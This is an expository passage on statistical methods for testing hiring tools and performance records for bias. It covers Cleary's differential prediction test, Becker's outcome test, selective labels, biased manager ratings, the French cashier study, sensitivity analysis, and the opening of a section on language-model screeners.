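Audits and repeated grading can show that recruiters treated two groups differently, but not which applicants would have done the job well. An employer that has used a tool for a few years can get some evidence on this from its hires' job performance. It can check whether people from different groups with the same score perform equally well. It can also check whether hires from one group outperform hires from the other, which may mean that the better-performing group was held to a higher standard. Both checks need a measure of performance that treats the groups alike, and managers' ratings may be biased.

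### Cleary's test for a score

In *Test Bias*, Cleary (1966) examined whether SAT scores predicted college grades equally well for Black and white students at three integrated colleges. She considered a test biased if its predictions for a group were consistently too high or too low. She published a journal article on the subject in 1968, and the method is now named after her. It detects what psychologists call differential prediction, in which the same score goes with different average performance in different groups.

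To apply the method to a hiring tool, the employer fits this equation to its records of hires:

Y = β₀ + β₁X + β₂G + β₃XG + e

Y is performance, X is the tool's score, G is 0 for group A and 1 for group B, and e is whatever the score doesn't explain. For group A, the equation is a line with intercept β₀ and slope β₁. For group B, the intercept is β₀ + β₂ and the slope is β₁ + β₃. If β₂ and β₃ are both zero, both groups have the same line.

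Suppose the company's salespeople close the following numbers of deals a year:

| Tool's score | Average deals, group A | Average deals, group B |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 45 |
| 70 | 45 | 50 |
| 80 | 50 | 55 |

Here β₁ is 0.5, β₂ is 5 and β₃ is zero. The score underpredicts sales for group B, whose members sell more than members of group A with the same score. Someone from B with a score of 60 sells as much as someone from A with 70, so the tool in effect takes ten points off everyone in B. If the company interviews only people who score at least 70, it turns away members of B who would sell as much as the members of A it interviews.

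Kleinberg and colleagues describe how such a pattern could arise in college admissions. If teachers write weaker recommendation letters than students of one race deserve, those students will earn better grades than their letters suggest. Only an algorithm that has access to race can detect this and adjust for it.

The slopes can differ too. If ten extra points go with five more deals in group A but only two more in group B, β₃ is −0.3, and the score predicts performance less strongly in group B. Aguinis and Culpepper show in *Improving Our Understanding of Predictive Bias in Testing* how noise alone can cause this. If nothing important is missing from the equation, the slope an employer observes is the true slope multiplied by the score's reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that isn't noise. A true slope of 0.625 would look like 0.5 in a group with a reliability of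 0.8, and like 0.2 in a group with a reliability of 0.32. A tool that often misreads group B's résumés could have that effect.

### What decades of research on tests found

The largest body of evidence concerns written tests, and it mostly shows the opposite of the example. *Differential Validity and Differential Prediction*, a chapter by a committee of the US National Research Council, analysed the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB), which public employment offices used to refer people to jobs. The committee used 72 studies of particular jobs, covering 6,290 Black and 11,923 nonminority employees. The slopes differed significantly in only two studies. In 26 of the other 70, the heights of the lines differed, and in 25 of those the line for Black employees was lower. A single line for everyone therefore tended to overpredict Black employees' performance slightly. In the median study, it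 overpredicted the performance of a Black employee with an average score by 0.13 standard deviations of the performance measure.

Black test-takers typically scored about one standard deviation lower than white ones, but their measured job performance differed far less. The same regression line can still fit both groups because the test predicted performance poorly. Its average correlation with performance was 0.19 for nonminority employees and 0.12 for Black employees. With a correlation of 0.19, a difference of one standard deviation in test scores predicts a difference of only about a fifth of a standard deviation in performance. An employer that hired only the top scorers would therefore shut out many Black applicants for a small gain in performance, even though the test didn't underpredict their performance.

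Tests can overpredict or underpredict women's performance. *Investigating differential prediction by gender in employment-oriented personality measures* reports differential prediction in a third of its comparisons across nine US military jobs, and in most of those cases women's performance was overpredicted. But aptitude tests underpredict women's college grades. Adding high-school grades reduces the error without eliminating it, according to the dissertation *Once Upon a Time in the Test*.

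By the 2000s, most personnel psychologists accepted that the lines predicting job performance from test scores rarely differ in slope between ethnic groups, and that differences in the lines' height usually favour minorities. In 2010, Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce challenged both conclusions in *Revival of Test Bias Research in Preemployment Testing*.

They argued that most studies were too weak to detect different slopes. One analysis of the GATB had compared 17,020 white and 1,212 Black workers and found no difference in slope. By their calculation, it had only about a 10% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in its own data. Large samples had not made up for the narrow range of test scores, the noisy performance ratings, and the much smaller size of one group.

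They object to the finding about heights because test scores are noisy. Suppose ability determines performance in the same way in both groups, but group A averages 60 and group B averages 50 on a test with a reliability of 0.8. Someone who scores well above their group's average has probably had some luck, so the best estimate of their ability lies a fifth of the way back towards that average. For a score of 70, the estimate is 68 for a member of A and 66 for a member of B, so the test seems to favour B by two points. Using typical values for a test of mental ability, Aguinis and colleagues calculated that even if the underlying relationship were the same in both groups, a study of 250 people would find a difference in height 12% of the time, and a study of 1,500 people would find one 46% of the time.

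The two-point difference still matters to an employer who selects on the score, since members of B who score 70 will do slightly worse on average than members of A with the same score. But the difference comes from noise and is not evidence of how ability turns into performance. If biased labels led a tool to take two points off group B's scores, that error would cancel the one from noise, and a single line would fit both groups, which would hide the bias.

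Berry and Zhao (2015) replied in *Addressing Criticisms of Existing Predictive Bias Research* with a method that avoids the disputed significance test and corrects for such statistical distortions. They found that cognitive tests still generally overpredicted African Americans' job performance, whether or not the slopes differed. *On the Assessment of Predictive Bias in Selection Systems With Multiple Predictors* (2021), funded by the College Board, which owns the SAT, found that the usual patterns by race also hold when an institution combines several predictors.

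Aguinis and Culpepper revisited the argument using College Board data from 176 colleges. They compared 29,734 Black and 35,681 Latino students with more than 300,000 white students. In all 247 Black–white and 264 Latino–white comparisons, giving each group its own line, with a different height and slope, fitted the data better than using a single line for both. This is good evidence that the lines differ, but a better fit doesn't show whether the difference is large or whom it favours.

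Some of the difference may come from students' high schools rather than their ethnicity. Mbekeani and Koretz point out in *Differential Prediction for Disadvantaged Students and Schools* that Black and Hispanic students may attend high schools whose graduates of every race get lower grades than their test scores predict. A hiring tool that ignores where people trained could produce the same pattern.

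The criticism of slopes has held up better than the criticism of heights, at least for Black workers taking cognitive tests. But this research doesn't establish how well a résumé screener predicts performance for each group, because the GATB wasn't trained to imitate recruiters and so couldn't pick up bias from their decisions. In *Reducing subgroup differences in personnel selection through the application of machine learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) wrote that they knew of no systematic study of differential prediction in machine-learning scores. They also proved that adjusting an algorithm to narrow group gaps almost always creates differential prediction. Before blaming the labels, an employer that finds two different lines should therefore ask whether the vendor made such an adjustment.

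### Becker's outcome test and the problem of averages

The economist Gary Becker proposed a test of decisions rather than scores. Gaebler and Goel explain it with bank loans in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024). If Black borrowers repay more often than white borrowers, the bank may have lent only to exceptionally creditworthy Black applicants. Likewise, if hires from group B outperform hires from group A, recruiters may have held group B to a higher standard.

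But the average hire's performance depends on how good the applicants were as well as on the bar. Take the earlier case in which productivity runs evenly from 0 to 100 in group A and from 0 to 80 in group B, and the bar for A is 50. The table shows what happens with different bars for B:

| Bar for group B | Share of B hired | Average of B's hires | Average of A's hires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, the same as for A | 37.5% | 65 | 75 |
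| 60 | 25% | 70 | 75 |
| 70 | 12.5% | 75 | 75 |
| 75 | 6.25% | 77.5 | 75 |

In the top row, recruiters treat both groups alike, but comparing averages would suggest that they demanded more of group A. When the bar for group B is 60, recruiters discriminate against B, but the comparison still suggests discrimination against A. When B's bar is 70, the averages match, so a 20-point penalty against B looks like equal treatment.

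Statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality, because the average includes people far above the bar whom recruiters would have hired under almost any standard. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) reports, based on 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina, that this problem can produce misleading results in practice as well as in theory. The paper proposes a threshold test, which estimates the bar and the spread of quality in each group at the same time. Gaebler and Goel object that the data alone don't determine the test's results, which also depend on the exact mathematical form the researcher assumes.

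### Marginal hires

The productivity of the people who only just got hired shows where the bar was set. In the top row of the table, the weakest hires from both groups have a productivity of about 50. In the next row, the weakest hires have a productivity of 50 in group A and 60 in group B, so group B was held to a higher standard, though the averages don't show this.

Company records rarely identify marginal hires, the people who were only just hired, because recruiters record the decision but not how close it was. Researchers can't identify them by looking for the worst performers either, since some strong candidates have a bad year. They can instead compare strict evaluators with lenient ones. If a company assigns applicants to evaluators at random, each evaluator sees equally good applicants on average, so the extra people a lenient evaluator hires are the marginal ones.

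Suppose each evaluator sees 1,000 applicants from group A. The strict one has a bar of 60 and hires 400 people, who average 80. The lenient one has a bar of 50 and hires 500, who average 75. Total productivity is 32,000 for the strict evaluator's hires and 37,500 for the lenient one's. The extra 100 hires account for the difference of 5,500, so they average 55. The same calculation for group B gives:

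| | Strict evaluator's hires | Lenient evaluator's hires | Average of the extra hires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 400, averaging 80 | 500, averaging 75 | 55 |
| Group B, same bars as A | 250, averaging 70 | 375, averaging 65 | 55 |
| Group B, bars ten points higher | 125, averaging 75 | 250, averaging 70 | 65 |

If the evaluators treat the groups alike, the extra hires average 55 in both groups, but if the bars for B are ten points higher, B's extra hires average ten points more than A's. The researcher doesn't need to know how good the applicants were overall.

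Besides random assignment, the method requires that the lenient evaluator would hire everyone the strict one would, plus some others. If the two have different tastes, the extra hires include both people near the bar and people the strict evaluator misjudged. The gap between the two evaluators' bars should also be the same in both groups. Arnold and other researchers used this approach in 2018. Gaebler and Goel consider it statistically compelling but note that it works only where assignment is close to random and the records identify individual decision-makers. The Fortune 500 company in *Hiring as Exploration* met both conditions.

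For the tool itself, the marginal people are easy to find because their scores are just above the threshold. The employer can compare how those from each group perform. At the threshold, the outcome test and Cleary's test are the same, since both compare people from different groups with the same score.

Yu and Saint-Jacques (2022), in *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace*, adapted Becker's test to algorithms at LinkedIn, where they both worked. One of these, InstaJob, notifies members about new jobs. Its outcome is 0 if the member doesn't apply, 1 if the member applies and the application gets a recruiter's attention, and something in between if the member applies but the application gets no recruiter's attention. Yu and Saint-Jacques wanted to separate the algorithm's bias from its users' bias. But if recruiters ignore good applications from women, the recorded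 outcomes will be too low for women, and an algorithm that learned to copy the recruiters could pass the test.

### Adding selection rates to the test

Many employers can't identify their marginal hires. Gaebler and Goel offer a simpler check that uses only selection rates and average outcomes. It indicates a higher bar for group B if recruiters select a smaller share of B's applicants and B's hires also perform better on average.

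Suppose the bar for B is no higher than the bar for A. If B's applicants are at least as good as A's, recruiters will select at least as large a share of them. If B's applicants are weaker, B's hires will perform no better than A's. So if recruiters select a smaller share of B's applicants and B's hires perform better than A's, the bar for B must be higher.

This requires one group to be consistently stronger than the other, so that group B's share of applicants only rises or only falls as we move from the worst to the best. The condition fails if quality varies much more in one group, the same difficulty that Heckman and Siegelman raised about audits. In one of Gaebler and Goel's invented examples, a bank applies the same bar to two groups. It lends to 50% of the first group, of whom 62% repay, and to 38% of the second, of whom 67% repay. The second group's lower lending rate and higher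 repayment rate are both signs of discrimination against it, although there is none. Gaebler and Goel found that the condition held approximately in real data on loans, law students, bail and police searches, but they did not examine hiring.

The check gives few false alarms when the condition holds, but it can miss a lot of discrimination. In the table of bars above, it would detect none until the bar for B rose past 70, a penalty of more than 20 points, so a result of "no discrimination found" is only weak evidence that there is none.

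*Bias at the Borderline* (2026), a study of peer review, shows why requiring both signs matters. It compared papers by whether their authors came from Western, rich countries. Later citations of accepted papers followed the pattern that counts as evidence of a higher bar under the ordinary outcome test. But acceptance decisions showed no robust gap, so the combined test did not indicate discrimination.

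### Missing outcomes for the people the company rejected

Performance records are selective labels, meaning they exist only for people who were hired, and the missing applicants can distort Cleary's test. Suppose an applicant's productivity equals the tool's score plus an amount that only an interview reveals, and this amount is spread evenly from −20 to +20 in both groups. The score is then equally accurate for everyone. A manager who sees both parts hires people from group A if their total productivity is at least 50, and people from group B if it is at least 55.

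| Tool's score | All applicants, either group | Hires from A | Hires from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 55 | 57.5 |
| 60 | 60 | 65 | 67.5 |

People with a score of 40 got the job only if they did very well in the interview, so those the company hired are much better than their scores predict. This halves the slope of the line relating performance to score in both groups. Group B's line is also 2.5 points higher, because the manager demanded more of its members. An investigator might wrongly blame the tool for undervaluing B, when the manager's higher standard caused the gap. The same process produces bias reversal in a model trained on hires' outcomes.

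If the company had hired on the score alone, everyone with a score of 60 would have got the job, and their average would still be 60. The line would be correct above the hiring threshold, but the company would have no performance records for people below it. The correlation between score and performance would also look weaker, because the hires' scores would all be fairly similar. Psychologists call this restriction of range. Henderson (2021) simulated companies that hired the top 20% of applicants and found that estimates of how well three predictors worked were wrong in both size and direction, depending on how the companies selected them.

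Correcting for the missing applicants can change which group a test seems to favour. A 2020 analysis by Berry and other researchers concluded that cognitive tests underpredict Hispanic workers' performance by 0.21 standard deviations. *Challenging Conclusions About Predictive Bias Against Hispanic Test Takers in Personnel Selection* (2021) used 119 studies that each contained all the necessary figures, and found overprediction of 0.04 to 0.20. The two analyses disagreed partly because they corrected differently for restricted range. As Aguinis and Culpepper recount, critics of the newer analysis replied that some restriction must have occurred because employers don't hire at random. Its defenders answered that most of the original studies don't describe the applicants, so the information needed to correct for the restriction is missing.

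Becker's test can locate the bar without outcomes for rejected applicants, but it can't show how many good people fell below it. A higher bar for B may also come from any stage of hiring. If the tool, a recruiter and an interviewer each removed some applicants, the employer has to examine the people who narrowly passed each stage to find where the higher bar arose.

### Telling world 1 from world 2

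The company's archive fits both world 1, where recruiters wrongly marked down 80 of group B's 400 qualified applicants, and world 2, where those 80 were unsuited to the job. The later performance of marginal applicants would distinguish the two. Suppose a more lenient recruiter passes 360 people from B instead of 320. The extra 40 would do well in world 1 and badly in world 2. In group A, any extra people would do badly in both worlds, because the recruiters had already passed everyone who was qualified. Comparing the average outcomes of the people the recruiters originally passed would not distinguish the worlds, because they all do well in both.

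Cleary's approach can also tell the two worlds apart. The screener that used a certificate and a club is the same in both worlds, and it scores certificate holders 1.00 in group A and 0.80 in group B. In world 1, every certificate holder in group B can do the job, so 0.80 is too low. In world 2, only 80% of them can, so 0.80 is correct.

The company could randomly select and hire 25 new applicants from B who score 0.80. All 25 would do well in world 1, but about 20 would in world 2, where the chance of all 25 doing well is about four in 1,000. The selection has to be random because a manager who interviewed the applicants and picked the best 25 might get 25 successes in world 2 as well.

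If label bias and a real difference each account for half the gap, 90% of these applicants would do well, which is 22 or 23 out of 25. A group of 25 is too small to distinguish this result from the other two. With 200 random hires, the margin of error would be about five percentage points either way, small enough to distinguish 90% from 80%, but few companies would hire 200 people at random to find out.

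## Test whether the performance record is itself biased

An employer that checks a tool's scores against its hires' performance is trusting the performance record, which may contain the same bias as the scores. In an earlier example, salespeople from group B closed five more deals a year than salespeople from group A with the same score, so the tool undervalued them. Suppose the company had kept managers' ratings instead of sales figures, and that the ratings matched sales except that managers gave group B too little credit:

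| Tool's score | Rating, group A | Accurate rating, group B | Managers take 5 off B | Managers take 8 off B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 45 | 40 | 37 |
| 70 | 45 | 50 | 45 | 42 |
| 80 | 50 | 55 | 50 | 47 |

If managers take five points off group B's ratings, the two groups' regression lines coincide and the score passes the test for differential prediction, although it is as unfair as before. If they take eight points off, the tool seems to overrate group B, and the employer might lower B's scores further.

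*The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) describes a company that makes this mistake. It trains a model to predict employees' performance reviews from their résumés, then checks the model's fairness on reviews held back from training. This check can catch a model that merely memorized its training examples, but it can't detect a bias that runs through all the reviews because it treats them as correct.

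Becker's outcome test has the same weakness. When recruiters set a higher bar for group B, its marginal hires averaged 65 and group A's averaged 55. If managers rated everyone in group B ten points too low, both sets of hires would average 55 in the record, and the test would not detect the higher bar.

### Ratings compared with objective measures

If supervisors are biased, one might expect a larger gap between groups in their ratings than in countable measures such as units produced or days absent. Psychologists have examined this mostly for Black and white workers. They express the gap as d, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, with positive numbers favouring white workers.

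Ford, Kraiger and Schechtman (1986), in *Study of Race Effects in Objective Indices and Subjective Evaluations of Performance*, combined 53 samples that had both kinds of measure for the same employees. McKay and McDaniel (2006), in *A Reexamination of Black–White Mean Differences in Work Performance*, later pooled 572 comparisons and summarized the earlier research, including a 2002 analysis by Chung-Yan and Cronshaw:

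| Analysis | Gap in ratings | Gap in objective measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ford and colleagues | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Chung-Yan and Cronshaw | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| McKay and McDaniel, all data | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| McKay and McDaniel, without the GATB studies | 0.21 | 0.21 |

McKay and McDaniel found a gap of 0.27 across all their data. If performance follows a bell curve, this gap puts the average Black worker ahead of about 39% of white workers, instead of the 50% expected with no gap. The last row of the table shows that the difference between ratings and objective measures in their data came from the studies of the General Aptitude Test Battery, which used ratings almost exclusively and had a larger gap of 0.40.

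*Ethnic group differences in measures of job performance* (Roth, Huffcutt and Bobko, 2003) found larger gaps on some objective measures than in ratings. The gap in quantity of work was 0.32 in counts and 0.09 in ratings. For job knowledge, it was 0.55 on tests and 0.15 in ratings, and for absence it was 0.23 in records and 0.13 in ratings. The figures for quantity rest on only three and five samples, but the pattern gives little support to the idea that supervisors' prejudice explains most of the gap.

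The rival explanation is that the gaps are partly real. McKay and McDaniel found the largest gaps on job-knowledge tests (0.53) and work samples (0.42), which simulate part of a job. The gap was only 0.09 for absence. Across 11 types of measure, the gap tended to be larger where performance was more closely related to cognitive test scores. They suggest that average differences in cognitive ability may be one cause, though they call their discussion of causes largely speculative. Unequal schooling could produce the same pattern, as could managers who train some employees less than others.

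Similar gaps in ratings and counts don't prove that the ratings are fair, because the counts may be biased too. McKay and McDaniel included studies in which Black and white police officers patrolled areas with different crime rates, and they had no data to test for unequal opportunity. Biases in opposite directions may also cancel out across companies. Some supervisors may underrate Black workers out of prejudice, while others may overrate them for fear of a discrimination claim.

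A 1985 analysis by Kraiger and Ford suggests that performance ratings vary with the rater's race. White raters scored white workers 0.37 standard deviations higher than Black workers, and Black raters scored Black workers 0.45 standard deviations higher than white workers. If both groups of raters were judging similar people, at least one group was wrong. But the analysis mixed laboratory studies with real workplaces, and only 14 samples had Black raters.

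Ratings can closely track work performance and still be biased. Kraiger and Ford (1990), in *The Relation of Job Knowledge, Job Performance, and Supervisory Ratings*, found across 25 studies that ratings followed measured work performance more closely for Black workers than for white workers. This counts against the suspicion that supervisors pay less attention to what Black workers do. But the correlation for Black workers would be the same if supervisors subtracted five points from every Black worker's rating.

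An employer can't judge from these averages whether its own managers are fair, so it has to compare their ratings with counted output among its own staff. If two groups with similar opportunities sell equally well but one gets lower ratings, the employer can ask the managers what besides sales influenced their ratings.

### Ratings of women's potential

An employer can also treat a rating as a forecast and check whether it comes true. Benson, Li and Shue (2021), in *“Potential” and the Gender Promotion Gap*, did this for about 30,000 management-track employees of a large retail chain, which rated performance and potential separately. Women were rated higher than men on performance but lower on potential. Somers, in a summary for MIT Sloan, where Li teaches, reports that women's potential ratings were 8.3% lower and that women were 14% less likely to be promoted. Benson and colleagues estimate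 that the lower potential ratings account for 30% to 50% of the promotion gap.

Women went on to perform better than men with the same potential rating, both on average and near the threshold for promotion, so the ratings were not accurate forecasts. The result near the threshold matters more because it avoids the problem of infra-marginality.

A column in The Japan Times, *stereotypes hold women back* (2021), accepts the study as evidence but notes that bias isn't the only possible explanation, and that critics can challenge the size of the effect or its interpretation. For example, potential is meant to describe how someone would do in a bigger job, so a woman's good work in her present job doesn't refute a low rating. The finding about women near the line for promotion answers part of this objection. But to the extent that later performance ratings also reflected managers' opinions, generous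 grading of women's work could have made the earlier forecasts look too low. Fear that women would leave is a weaker justification for low ratings, since Somers reports that they were less likely to quit.

The study also shows that the builder's choice of label can change which sex a hiring tool favours. If the inputs revealed the applicant's sex, a tool trained on this company's performance ratings would tend to favour women, while one trained on its potential ratings would tend to favour men.

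### The French supermarket study

The concern in both kinds of research above is that managers may misjudge employees' work. Bias can also change the work itself. *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Glover, Pallais and Pariente, 2017) found this in 34 stores of a French grocery chain.

The researchers followed 204 new cashiers on six-month contracts, 28% of whom had names of North African or sub-Saharan African origin. French law forbids asking workers their ethnicity, so an outside organization classified the names. Each cashier worked under different managers on different days. A computer program set the schedules, and new cashiers, unlike senior ones, couldn't state preferences. Minority and majority cashiers therefore worked with the same managers under similar conditions. The researchers confirmed this by comparing the two groups' hours, busy days and types of shift.

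Glover and colleagues measured managers' bias with an implicit association test. Managers sorted names and adjectives to the left or right of a screen as fast as they could. In one round, North African names shared a side with words such as "incompetent", and in another, French names did. The faster a manager was in the first round compared with the second, the higher the bias score. By the usual thresholds, 66% of the managers showed moderate to severe bias against North African workers, and 9% showed little or none.

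Biased managers may simply be worse managers. The researchers therefore compared each cashier's work on different days, then subtracted the change among majority cashiers from the change among minority cashiers:

y = α + β₁(minority × bias) + β₂(bias) + δ + controls + e

Here y is a cashier's performance on a given day, and δ is a constant for each cashier, which removes fixed differences in skill. The effect of interest is β₁. It is the extra change in a minority cashier's performance when the manager is one standard deviation more biased:

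| Measure | Average, all cashiers | Extra change for minority cashiers |
|---|---|---|
| Absence | 1.6% of days | +1.0 percentage point |
| Time worked beyond the schedule | About zero | −3.3 minutes |
| Items scanned per minute | 18.5 | −0.28 |
| Time between customers | 28.7 seconds | +1.2 seconds |

The small effects at the till add up over a day. Glover and colleagues estimate that majority cashiers served 162 customers a day and minority cashiers about three more, a difference that could be due to chance. On days with unbiased managers, minority cashiers served about 14 more customers than majority cashiers, or 9%. That would move the average minority cashier from the 53rd to the 79th percentile.

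An employer that compared overall averages would therefore have found equal performance and might have concluded that it treated both groups alike. Glover and colleagues think it more likely that the chain held minority applicants to a higher standard, and that biased managers then cancelled out the resulting performance advantage. In their survey of former cashiers, 16% of minority workers had more than a high-school education, compared with 5% of majority workers.

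The survey also gave clues to how the managers had this effect. Minority cashiers didn't report that biased managers disliked them or gave them worse registers, and these managers were less likely to assign them cleaning. But minority cashiers were slightly less likely to remember the biased managers, and cashiers overall scanned about 1.5 more items a minute under managers they later remembered. The biased managers seem to have avoided minority cashiers, who then made less effort. Only about half of the people surveyed responded, and the study doesn't rule out that biased managers triggered unconscious anxiety about stereotypes in minority cashiers.

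Because the schedules were nearly random, this is strong evidence that the manager on duty affected the work, but somewhat weaker evidence that bias was the reason. Managers took the test an average of 17 months after the period studied, and earlier bad experiences with minority workers could have shaped their scores, although Glover and colleagues think this unlikely. The test is also noisy, with a correlation of only about 0.56 between two scores from the same person, which probably makes the estimated effects too small. The comparison under unbiased managers covers few days, and the estimate of customers served assumes that each customer buys 25 items. A day with a biased manager didn't make minority cashiers faster during the rest of the week, so they weren't just saving their effort for less biased managers.

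Suppose the chain trained a hiring tool on scanning speed. The tills recorded the speeds correctly, and a minority applicant really would scan more slowly in these stores than under unbiased managers. Whether this counts as label bias depends on what we mean by job performance. The labels are accurate if we mean performance under the chain's current managers, but too low for minority applicants if we mean performance under managers who treat everyone alike.

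We therefore can't always divide a gap into errors in the label and differences in the world. Fawkes and colleagues give an example from lending, where a bank's interest rate affects whether a borrower repays. If the bank charges one group more without good reason, more of that group may default, and the accurate record of defaults will then seem to justify refusing them loans. An employer can similarly affect performance through training, shifts and sales territories, so it can reduce the resulting difference by changing its own conduct.

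### Why the records give only a sum

As in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, write each person's record as the true value plus an error, R = Q + E. Averaging within each group and subtracting one group from the other gives:

recorded gap = real gap + gap in label error

The employer sees only the left-hand side. To prove that the records can't determine the two parts, take any pair of values for Q and E that fits them. Now suppose that everyone in group B is better than this by some amount d, and that the record understates each of them by a further d. Then

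(Q + d) + (E − d) = Q + E = R

The archive doesn't change, so every average, model and statistical test that uses only the archive gives the same result, even though the real gap has shrunk by d and the gap in label error has grown by d. For yes-or-no labels, d can't be so large that more than 100% of a group would be qualified, but this still leaves a wide range of possible values.

Kleinberg and colleagues argue that algorithms make it easier to find the source of a gap, because an investigator can rerun them with different inputs or objectives. This works for any gap the tool adds between the label and the score. It doesn't separate bias from real differences in the gap already in the labels, since every rerun starts from the same R.

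Testing the performance record for bias requires information from outside the archive. *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (2026) describes a way to recover a true outcome from a biased record by using other measures that the source of the bias doesn't affect. In hiring, one such measure might be a work sample that graders mark without knowing the applicant's group. If the recorded gap were eight points and the gap on the work sample were three, the other five would be label error. But this assumes that the work sample captures what matters in the job and does so equally well for both groups, which the archive can't confirm.

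### How much label bias would explain the gap

An employer without such a measure can ask how much label bias it would take to change its conclusion. This is called sensitivity analysis. In the running example, with 40% of group A and 32% of group B recorded as "good", the true share of B qualified is 0.32 / (1 − m), where m is the share of B's qualified applicants whom recruiters marked down. Assume for now that they made no other mistakes:

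| Share of qualified B applicants marked down (m) | True share of B qualified | Real gap, A minus B | Gap in label error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.0% | 8.0 points | 0 |
| 0.1 | 35.6% | 4.4 points | 3.6 points |
| 0.2 | 40.0% | 0 | 8.0 points |
| 0.3 | 45.7% | −5.7 points | 13.7 points |

The last two columns always add up to eight points. The real gap is zero when m is 0.2, which is one minus the impact ratio of 0.80. The same subtraction works for other ratios under these assumptions. If the recruiters' decisions had an impact ratio of 0.65, the recruiters would have had to mark down 35% of the qualified people in B to account for the whole gap.

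An audit study of the same recruiters can narrow the range. If they reject 40 of 200 qualified invented applicants from group B and none from group A, the best estimate of m is 0.2, plus or minus about 0.055. The true share of B qualified would then be between 37% and 43%. That would rule out a real gap of eight points, but not one of two points in either direction.

The employer should vary its other assumptions too. If recruiters also marked down a tenth of the qualified people in group A, A's true rate would be 44.4%, and m would have to be 0.28 to close the gap. If they instead passed 80 unqualified people from A and made no mistakes about B, both groups would have a true rate of 32%.

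### How fragile fairness checks are

Wrong labels also affect checks of the tool itself, as in the experiment on applicants' age. Suppose a tool selects 400 people from group A, of whom the records show 300 as qualified, and 320 from group B, of whom the records show 240 as qualified. In both groups, it has then selected 75% of the people recorded as qualified. Now suppose that 80 people in B recorded as "not good" were in fact qualified, as in world 1. The tool may have selected all of them, none of them or any number in between:

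| Measure | Group A | Group B, from the records | Group B, with 80 wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants selected | 40% | 32% | 32% |
| Share of qualified applicants selected | 75% | 75% | 60% to 80% |
| Share of selected applicants who are qualified | 75% | 75% | 75% to 100% |

A tool that seems to treat qualified people equally may be missing many more of them in group B. The low end, 60%, is more worrying because a tool trained on the recruiters' verdicts will probably reject the same people they wrongly rejected. With 20 wrong labels instead of 80, the middle range would still run from 71% to 76%.

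*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) derived bounds of this kind for COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will commit another crime. ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS made different errors about Black and white defendants. One popular reply was that the error rates differed only because the rearrest rates differed.

But the records show arrests, not crimes. Fogliato and colleagues considered a case in which police had missed enough white reoffenders (12% of white defendants) to make the true rates of reoffending equal. The disparities were larger than in the records for most ways of dividing the missed reoffenders between the tool's high-risk and low-risk ratings. So the disparities could remain even if the true rates were equal.

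Fawkes and colleagues turned the approach into a general procedure, which they call causal sensitivity analysis:

1. The analyst draws a diagram of what affects what. For label bias, arrows run from the true outcome and from group membership to the recorded label. Another arrow may run from the applicant's other characteristics, if those also affect the recorder's mistakes.
2. The analyst chooses a limit on the bias, such as "at most 5% of labels are wrong", and adds any other assumptions.
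3. A computer program searches all the possibilities that fit the diagram, the limit and the data, and reports the smallest and largest values that the fairness measure could have. The analyst repeats this with different limits.

They applied the procedure to models trained on 14 common fairness datasets. Comparisons of selection rates were the most robust to bias, comparisons of error rates were less robust, and comparisons of how often selected people succeed in each group were the least robust. On one income dataset, when they allowed up to 5% of labels to be wrong and 5% of the population to be missing, the upper bound on the gap in error rates reached the highest possible value.

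Selection rates are robust because calculating them doesn't require labels, but an employer looking for the source of a gap can't use them to distinguish world 1 from world 2. Checks that compare predictions with performance could distinguish the two, but they depend most on accurate labels.

The same contrast appears when a builder forces a model to satisfy a fairness rule. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) finds that wrong labels for a disadvantaged group don't affect a rule requiring equal selection rates, but generally disrupt a rule requiring the model to select the same share of qualified people from each group. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports experiments in which label bias harmed fairness more than having too few people from the disadvantaged group in the data. Even when that group's labels were only slightly biased, it could be better to leave the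 group out of training.

The bounds in a sensitivity analysis are worst cases, and extra assumptions can narrow them, sometimes too much. Suppose the recruiters made their 80 mistakes at random among qualified people in group B, regardless of what was on the résumés. The tool would then have selected about 60 of those 80 people, and its selection rate for qualified people in B would match the 75% in the records. But if the recruiters mainly rejected people with foreign degrees, and the tool learned to do the same, the rate could be close to 60%. Fawkes and colleagues therefore advise analysts to start with as few assumptions as possible, so that they can see which later assumption produces a reassuring answer. The employer could check whether the mistakes were random by having new graders reassess a sample of the rejected applicants from B, some with foreign degrees and some without.

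## Find the source when the tool is a general language model

Some hiring tools use a general language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, rather than learning from an employer's records. The vendor gives the model a job description, an applicant's résumé and a written instruction such as "rate this applicant from 1 to 5". Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) explain in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* that the model can do this without learning from human ratings of past applicants.

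If a general language model passes 40% of group A and 32% of group B, bias in the company's past hiring decisions can't be the reason, because the model wasn't trained on them, unless its instructions include examples of those decisions. The gap may still come from a real difference between the applicants or from another source of bias.

### Where bias can enter

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. This stage, called pre-training, produces a base model. The text describes men and women differently. For example, *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that letters of recommendation tend to describe women as warm and men as assertive.

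In post-training, developers then turn the base model into an assistant by training it on example answers and rewarding it for the kinds of answers people prefer. These preferences are labels too, but they record which answer somebody liked, not whom an employer hired or who did a job well. If raters dislike anything that looks prejudiced against women, a model could learn to avoid giving women low scores, even deserved ones.

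A third possible source is the vendor's instruction and any company details the vendor adds. A vendor may also train the model further on an employer's own decisions. Those decisions then serve as labels, and the model can learn the recruiters' bias from them.

Unless the employer supplies performance records, nothing in this process checks the model's ratings against how well people do the job.

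### What happens when only the group changes

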